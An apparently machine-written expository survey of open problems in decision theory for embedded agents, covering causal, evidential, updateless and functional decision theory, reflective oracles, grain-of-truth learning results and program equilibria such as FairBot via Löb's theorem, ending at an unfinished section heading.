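# Extortion, coordination and mutual prediction as open problems in decision theory

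## The three open problems and the decision theories behind them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available acts, given its beliefs and desires. In most formal models, the world responds to what the agent does, but nobody in that world has examined the agent beforehand. These models have trouble with extortion, coordination and mutual prediction, which involve other parties who reason about the agent before it acts. A blackmailer looks for victims who will pay. Two people who need to match their actions without talking must each guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too.

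### Agents inside their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty through two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. To him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can compare possible inputs and pick the best, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

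Other reasoners can therefore model Emmy. They can learn as much about her as she can about the objects around her, by watching her, simulating her or, if she is a program, reading her source code. Her environment is larger than she is, so it can also contain a copy of her. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decision controlled both.

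Ordinary decision-making comes down to computing argmax *f*(*a*): list the acts, work out the outcome *f*(*a*) of each, take the act with the best outcome. Emmy has no such function, since her own choice is one more fact about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant list seven problems in adapting decision theory to agents like her:

- counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if the agent did something it will not in fact do;
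- Newcomblike reasoning, where the agent deals with copies of itself;
- reasoning about other agents in general, whether or not they resemble it;
- extortion, where someone threatens the agent to win a concession;
- coordination, where several agents do well only if their choices fit together;
- logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give;
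- logical updatelessness, the task of extending updateless decision theory (explained below) to agents that have not worked out every consequence of what they know.

Three of these problems involve other agents with their own aims: reasoning about other agents, extortion and coordination. Demski and Garrabrant spend most of their decision-theory chapter on counterfactuals and copies, and mention extortion and coordination only in the list.

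Their closest remark is about predictors. Someone who can foresee how an agent will respond to each piece of news can steer the agent by choosing which news to pass on. But the agent chooses its pattern of responses, and the predictor can only choose among the situations that pattern allows. For example, an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do can never hear an accurate prediction of its action. Blackmail has much the same structure, with the threat as the news and the victim's willingness to pay as the pattern of responses.

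### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to introduce the tools game theorists use in such cases. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
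| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 2 each, to mutual defection, which earns them 1 each.

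### The same game against an exact copy

Now suppose the two players are identical copies of one deterministic program, and each knows this. Both copies will do the same thing, so two of the four outcomes are impossible. Decision theorists disagree about what this implies for an agent's choice.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. Its choice does not affect the copy in the other room, so it assigns some fixed probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2*p*, and defection is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defection is worth one point more for every value of *p*. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

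An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would be certain that its copy had cooperated too, so cooperation is worth 2. By the same reasoning, defection is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm and to consider what would follow from each output it could return. Every program that calls the algorithm on the same input receives the same output, and any logically equivalent program also produces it. The agent takes all of these effects into account and picks the output whose consequences it likes best. Against a copy of itself, returning "cooperate" means that both cooperate, and the agent gets 2.

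Functional decision theory (FDT), which Dai regards as a variant of UDT, comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts the procedure. The paper expresses CDT, EDT and FDT in a common form, in which the agent always maximises expected value *V*. The theories differ only in the hypothetical they use to calculate it. The operator "do" sets one variable by hand and recalculates only what depends on it.

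| Theory | What the agent maximises | Cooperating with a copy | Defecting against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | E[*V* \| do(act = *a*)] | 2*p* | 2*p* + 1 |
| EDT | E[*V* \| act = *a*] | 2 | 1 |
| FDT | E[*V* \| do(output of the decision function = *a*)] | 2 | 1 |

EDT and FDT agents thus make the same choice here for different reasons, and those reasons lead them to different choices in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares use a standard example which supposes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent, at least on the simplest version of the theory, refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. An FDT agent smokes. The lesion does not run or predict her decision procedure, so she does not imagine it changing with her choice.

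### Logical dependence

UDT and FDT both rely on a link between outputs that come from the same computation, even though neither output causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence; "logical dependence" is a plainer name. They illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows the same number. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match only by coincidence, so repainting one would tell nobody anything about the colour of the other.

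The link need not be perfect for the agent to cooperate. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q* and the opposite choice otherwise. An agent that takes this into account values cooperation at 2*q* and defection at *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so it cooperates whenever *q* exceeds three quarters. In Soares and Fallenstein's example of an opponent who matches 90% of the time, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection 1.2.

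That calculation is easy because the problem supplies *q*. In practice the agent would have to work it out. It would need to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language or deliberately obscured, and to decide what to assume about an opponent that has only a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory formal answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe inferring the structure of these dependencies from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formula takes as given a graph of what depends on what, and they do not know how to construct that graph in general. EDT has a related gap. An agent already certain it will defect assigns probability zero to cooperating, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

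Decision theorists also dispute whether the higher score proves anything. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many of them think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, because defection does better whatever the copy does. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, an agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which contains $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the other only if she foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 untouched. Taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. People who take one box mostly end up rich, but Schwarz still calls their choice irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a foreseeable act, regardless of the theory that led the agent to it. Comparing winnings cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge the single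 act or the disposition behind it.

Even judged by money earned, agents that cooperate with likely copies of themselves can do worse than agents that defect. In a later essay, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai considers a population of mostly UDT-like agents and a few CDT agents, paired at random for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's type. Let *s* be the share of UDT agents. If they all cooperate, each gets 2*s* on average, and if they all defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate when they make up more than half of the population. The CDT agents then average 2*s* + 1, which is more than the cooperators get, and Dai leaves open what follows from that.

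### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Besides using logical dependence, UDT evaluates policies, which are rules that give an action for every observation the agent might make. The entry *updateless decision theory* on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, defines the best agent as the one whose policy looks best by its prior beliefs. The agent chooses its policy as if it had observed nothing yet, then takes the action the policy gives for what it has actually observed. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies.

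Demski and Garrabrant show the effect with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. An agent that decides after looking at the card will show a Low card, because then *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. Bob knows this, so when she hides a card he concludes that it is High and sets *p* to 1, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows the card, *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. A UDT agent compares these averages before looking, so it hides even a Low card.

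CDT agents can see the advantage of this in advance. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to face its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before being copied, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewritten program would earn 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it would see no reason to rewrite itself, because it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. To benefit, the agent must therefore make a commitment in time, which means fixing its later action so that others can rely on it. A UDT agent acts as if it had already made this commitment.

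A drawback is that the agent must be able to rank whole policies from a starting point at which it knew less. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent's earlier self could not have foreseen every situation. An agent that later thinks of new possibilities has no complete prior to use when choosing a policy.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

Although game theory deals with several agents from the start, the concept of Nash equilibrium does not fully cover these problems. It specifies which combinations of the players' strategies are stable, but does not explain how any one player comes to expect the others to play their part.

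In a Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers, a player doesn't need to predict the other's choice, because defection is best either way. In other games, the best choice depends on that prediction. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an example from Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. Every pair that adds up to exactly 10 is a Nash equilibrium. A player should write 6 if they expect the other to write 4, and 1 if they expect a 9, but no accepted rule determines which number to expect.

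Demski and Garrabrant state the objection more generally. Game theorists keep the players' beliefs consistent by telling the players what the world is like, but an embedded agent would have to learn this. If each agent tries to learn it by running the other's program, neither computation ever finishes. Testing for an equilibrium also requires changing one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, which cannot happen when the players are exact copies. Mutual cooperation fails this test, yet two identical programs can reach it and do better than they would at the equilibrium.

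UDT does not fill the gap either. Suppose a human plays Slepnev's game against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes and adapt to it, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less.

Dai acknowledged early on, in a discussion of UDT, that how its agents behave in games with several players was still an open question. He gave the example of a player A who may cheat a player B, after which B may punish A at some cost to herself. If A can predict B, then B does well to be someone who punishes, since A will foresee the punishment and not cheat. But A can reason the same way and resolve to cheat no matter what, expecting B to foresee this and conclude that punishing is pointless. Either outcome is stable once both players expect it. Game theorists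 usually dismiss the threat to punish by reasoning backwards from the last move, since once A has cheated, punishment only costs B money. Agents that choose their policies before the first move no longer reason that way, and Dai had no replacement for this method. His later essay still lists game theory among the unsolved problems and describes it as generally more confusing under UDT than anything CDT agents face.

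## Matching pennies between agents that predict each other

Slepnev's number game has many stable outcomes, and the players do not know which one to expect. Matching pennies has the opposite problem, because none of its outcomes is stable if the two agents predict each other perfectly. Each player lays down a penny showing heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the pennies match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Each cell lists the matcher's payoff first.

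| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Suppose each program predicts the other correctly and plays the best reply. If the matcher plays heads, the mismatcher plays tails, but then the matcher's best reply is tails, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the matcher plays tails, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

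### Simulating the other player

If both programs try to predict each other in the obvious way, by running each other, neither ever lays down a penny, because the matcher runs a copy of the mismatcher, which runs a copy of the matcher, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. Vizzini speculates about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

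The economist Ken Binmore described the same limit in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. A universal computer can predict the opposing machines perfectly, but not while taking part in the game itself. Extra computing power does not remove the problem. A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program will ever stop, could predict any ordinary program, but in general it could not predict an opponent that also has a halting oracle.

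A program can also search for a proof of what its opponent will do, which helps in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Proof search cannot help both players in matching pennies, because the contradiction arises however they make their predictions. If only one player can predict the other, there is no contradiction, and that player wins every time.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose probabilities. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability *b*. Heads is then worth *b* to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − *b*, so the matcher strictly prefers one side unless *b* is one half. A matcher that always plays its preferred side loses to a mismatcher that predicts this. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, both players choose heads half the time, and knowing these probabilities doesn't help either player win more often.

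This leaves two gaps. A deterministic program has no source of randomness, and a player who maximises expected value has no reason to play 50-50 against an opponent who does, because heads and tails are then worth the same.

### Learning from a grain of truth

Perhaps the players can learn from experience instead of needing each other's source code. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game against each other repeatedly. As Wyeth and colleagues describe it, each player knows their own payoffs and sees every move. Each starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays whatever maximises their expected payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

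Kalai and Lehrer proved that play will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if every player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow. Play then reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is within a small margin ε of the best available against the others' actual strategies.

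The condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also a Bayesian learner. The matcher's prior has to include the mismatcher's best reply to the mismatcher's own prior. That prior in turn has to include the matcher's best reply, and so on. The players need a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best reply to an opponent from this class is to cooperate until a defection looks likely enough and then defect forever. This reply is itself in the class, whatever prior the player started with. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's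 last move, the best reply may lie outside it.

Much larger classes can also leave out the opponent. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, has a prior over all computable environments, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI itself is uncomputable. If two AIXI agents played each other, neither's prior would include the other. A player also can't consider every possible strategy, because there are too many to put a useful prior on.

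John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this is more than bad luck. His result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which a player who must show their penny first cannot be sure of winning but a player who sees the other's penny can. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no class of strategies for such a game can have all of these properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
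- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability ε.
- Consistency: each player always has a reply in the class that is within ε of the best.

Matching pennies shows roughly why they conflict. Suppose the matcher follows a near-best reply from the class. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy D whose move the matcher makes with probability above ε in every round. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that always plays the opposite of D. If the mismatcher follows that strategy, the matcher loses with probability above ε in every round. This contradicts the assumption that the matcher's strategy is a near-best reply, because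 a matcher that had learned to predict this opponent could win every round.

### How a reflective oracle works

Fallenstein and colleagues approach the regress by letting the players, which are still programs, flip coins and consult a shared device called a reflective oracle. A query to the oracle asks whether a program *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, where *p* is a number between 0 and 1. *M* may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle sometimes has to answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

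Three rules fix what it may answer:

| Probability that *M* returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than *p* | Always 1 |
| Less than *p* | Always 0 |
| Exactly *p* | Either, with any probability |

The last rule avoids the liar paradox. A program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to return 1, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the rule lets the oracle randomise.

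It remains to show that a single oracle can follow these rules for every query at once. The proof treats this as a search for a fixed point. It considers lists that give, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1 and, for each program, the probability that it returns 1. Any such list can be revised by applying the oracle's rules to the programs' listed probabilities to get new answers, and by following each program for one step to get its new probability. A list that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle.

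Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a list exists. The theorem requires the permitted revisions to form a set without gaps, which they do because the oracle can randomise. The required answer switches from 0 to 1 as a program's probability rises past *p*, and when it equals *p* the oracle may use any probability in between. Without that freedom, the answer would jump and the liar program would have no consistent answer.

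An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. Call the actions 1 and 0, and let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be their values on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2,

which exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether this program is more likely than not to return 1, and takes the action that matches the answer. The agent makes a single query and stops, so the regress never starts.

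In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. Heads is worth *b* to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − *b*, so the matcher's program returns 1 with probability (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2 = *b*. The same calculation gives 1 − *a* for the mismatcher.

Suppose *b* were above one half. The oracle would have to answer 1 to the matcher, who would always play heads, making *a* equal to 1. The mismatcher would then always play tails, making *b* equal to 0, which contradicts the assumption. A *b* below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way, with heads and tails swapped, so *b* is one half. Similarly, *a* must be one half, because any other value would make the mismatcher's choice certain. Both agents play 50-50, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

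This closes both gaps in the textbook account. It also lets an agent treat its opponent as an ordinary part of the world, without a separate list of players. But the agents follow CDT, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that any group of them will play a Nash equilibrium. Two copies of the same agent would therefore still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A class that contains its own best replies

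In that setting the agents already have a full model of the world, including each other's programs. Leike and colleagues also use reflective oracles, but for agents that must learn. They consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with coin flips and access to one fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy.

The class also contains the beliefs and best replies that the grain of truth requires. A prior over all programs includes some that never finish and so give no move, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. A program can find any strategy's probabilities by querying the oracle with different values of *p* and narrowing the range. It can therefore compute a weighted mixture of every strategy in the class, which serves as a player's prior. A program can also find the best reply to this prior by using the oracle to compare the values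 of the available moves, as in the one-shot game. This reply belongs to the class because it is also a program that uses the oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 work had not fully formulated or proved an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied the missing proof for known repeated games and showed that the players do not need to know their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come to play approximately 50-50.

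Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because the class lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that goes through a numbered list of all programs. In round *t*, it asks the oracle which move program *t* would be more likely to make, and makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in at least one round each of them makes a move that this strategy never makes in that round.

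Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a separate objection in 2001. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, heads and tails will almost never be worth exactly the same. Rational players then stop randomising, and they either fail to predict each other or pass up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also has enough freedom in how it fills in the missing probabilities to make the two values exactly equal. This is a fair reply to the theorem, though it means that 50-50 play depends on the oracle producing an exact tie.

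No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on its answers. The program takes the first *k* queries, assigns each an answer probability to a precision of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, and runs the programs concerned for *k* steps to check for violations of the rules. It then extends the list, or backtracks if no extension passes the check. Each answer eventually converges, but an observer cannot tell when the current guess is close enough.

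All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify, but speculate that it might suit partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. In Demski and Garrabrant's picture of an embedded agent, the agent is smaller than its world and so cannot hold even one complete and correct hypothesis about it. The truth is therefore missing from the agent's prior, and a theorem that assumes a grain of truth does not apply.

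### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds.

The second agent could do much better by playing the opposite of the sequence, and the first could win every round by always playing heads. Neither tries, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which makes it nearly certain that any departure from its current habit would bring zero reward forever. Both priors assign the truth some probability, but the agents never make the moves that would show them their mistake, so they never approach an equilibrium.

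The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore. In any computable game, if all the players do this over the class of environments that programs with access to the shared oracle can describe, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply tends to 1, even if they do not know at the start that they have opponents.

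The agents reach something weaker than the equilibrium that fully informed players can reach. They learn about the situations that come up, but may stay wrong about what would have happened in situations that never do. These errors may matter little in repeated matching pennies, but they matter more when the players' choices depend on a punishment that nobody has yet had to carry out.

### Learners that only track the value of actions

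Many practical learning programs do not model their opponents. They keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what happens to such learners when the environment responds to their policy as well as to the action they take. In one of its examples, human drivers cut off a self-driving car because they know that cars of its type drive cautiously.

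Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, is a counterpart to matching pennies. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will die if Death is in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the traveller's policy. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller, and surviving is worth 10. A traveller who always chooses the same city gets nothing, while one who chooses 50-50 survives half the time and averages 5, the highest possible average.

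Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner ever takes under it is the best available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and that the learner eventually takes the highest-valued action almost always. In Death in Damascus, only the 50-50 policy is ratifiable. If the traveller went to Damascus more often than not, so would Death, and Aleppo would be safer.

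Some learners cannot adopt that policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries something else a small and shrinking fraction of the time. It never chooses between two cities with equal probability, so it can never settle if it keeps exploring. A softmax learner gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities, and favours the best one more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. Bell and colleagues tested the softmax learner on a variant that pays 5 if Death catches the traveller in Aleppo, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Across thousands of simulated runs, it reliably reached that policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

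Slow cooling does not always make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues built a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy gives each action probability one third. They prove that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle in this game, because the rewards near that policy push it further away. They suspect, but have not proved, the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities. In simulations of that game, their learners kept cycling between moves.

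A learner that converges may still converge to a policy with a low payoff. In their version of the two-box problem, leaving the visible money pays 10 if the predictor expected it, and taking both boxes pays 5 if the predictor expected that. For any fixed prediction, taking both pays 5 more, so it is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore converge only to taking both boxes, which earns it 5. A learner that stops exploring may settle on leaving the money and earn 10, because it never corrects its estimate of what taking both boxes would pay.

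### Agents that predict themselves

The agents discussed so far treat their own choice as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove that separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. An agent that expects another to reason as it does can then treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, so it chooses as an EDT agent would.

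The meaning of "best response" also changes. An embedded best response takes into account how the agent's own action is correlated with the actions of others, rather than holding their strategies fixed. Meulemans and colleagues use this idea to define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents respond to the similarities that actually exist between them, and a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds to the similarities it believes exist.

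In their convergence theorem, Meulemans and colleagues show that agents will come close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth about the universe they share. They again use reflective oracles to ensure that a prior over all computable universes contains this grain of truth. The prior favours simpler universes, and two similar agents take less information to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agents start out expecting others to resemble them.

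How much this helps depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain if their choices are correlated. In matching pennies, the two players' payoffs always add up to one dollar, so any correlation that favours the matcher lowers the mismatcher's payoff by the same amount.

### Which equilibrium the theorems select

The results differ in what they assume and in where they say play will end up.

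| Result | Main assumptions | Where play ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer | Known repeated game; visible moves; Bayesian players whose priors contain a grain of truth | Close to some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game |
| Fallenstein and colleagues | CDT agents with a full model of the world and one shared oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game |
| Wyeth and colleagues, known game | Computable repeated game; Bayesian players; one shared oracle | Close to some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game |
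| Leike and colleagues, unknown game | Any computable game; Thompson sampling; one shared oracle | Near-best replies in situations that arise |
| Bell and colleagues | Accurate value estimates in the limit; a policy that settles down | A ratifiable policy |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Self-predicting Bayesian agents whose priors contain a grain of truth | Close to a subjective embedded equilibrium |

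These results share a weakness that does not show up in one-shot matching pennies, which has only one equilibrium. When a game has several, the theorems imply that the one played depends on what the players started with. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In Slepnev's game, one oracle would have the players write 5 and 5, and another would have them write 9 and 1. Both meet the definition of a reflective oracle, and the agents cannot choose which one they share.

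Priors play the same role for Bayesian learners. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the small class of strategies, two learners may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on how likely each thought an early defection was. Value-based learners have the same problem. Bell and colleagues consider a game in which a learner and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable, though the last earns an average of only two thirds.

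## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

CDT agents that share a reflective oracle know each other's full source code but still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other's move as fixed when choosing its own. If two people instead each write a program to play for them, and each program reads the other before it moves, a player can change what the opponent's program does by changing their own.

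In a *program game*, which Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's text as input, and the programs' outputs are the players' moves. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also require every permitted program to halt against every other, so that the game always has an outcome. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The moves those programs make need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

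Even a player who follows CDT rather than UDT or FDT has an ordinary causal reason to submit a program that cooperates under the right conditions, because the program is a commitment that the opponent can read. But both players can still end up defecting. If both submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching, because the other's program will defect regardless.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

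The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and trace it to papers by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard from the 1980s. To make the comparison, the program needs a copy of its own source code, which a programmer can supply with a standard self-reference technique called quining.

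If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent and earns at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game played only once.

If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, their cooperation is easy to break. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Two players who both want to cooperate must settle on the same text, character for character. A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would then have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation.

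### Löb's theorem and mutual proof

A better test would look at what the opponent does, but if both programs test this by running each other, neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so they can use these axioms to prove facts about how programs behave.

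As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of *P* exists. Löb's theorem is then:

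If ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

In words, if the system can prove that *P* would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove *P* itself.

This does not make proofs too easy, because a reliable system cannot prove □*P* → *P* for every statement. If *P* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

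Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the usual proof, which relies on a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → *P*, or "if this sentence has a proof, then *P*".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove □Ψ → *P*, and by checking the proof of Ψ it can also prove □Ψ. Together these give a proof of *P*. The system can follow this reasoning, so ⊢ □Ψ → □*P*.
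3. By assumption, ⊢ □*P* → *P*, so ⊢ □Ψ → *P*. But this is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, the system can also prove □Ψ. Combining this with □Ψ → *P* proves *P*.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots that need not share the same text. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. Likewise, □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would supply a proof of each, which would make both programs cooperate. Therefore:

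⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

By Löb's theorem, the system proves "*A* and *B*". Both programs find the proofs they search for and cooperate. There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different axioms. Vladimir Slepnev, who devised the number game discussed earlier, first proved the result for FairBot in an unpublished draft.

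### A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

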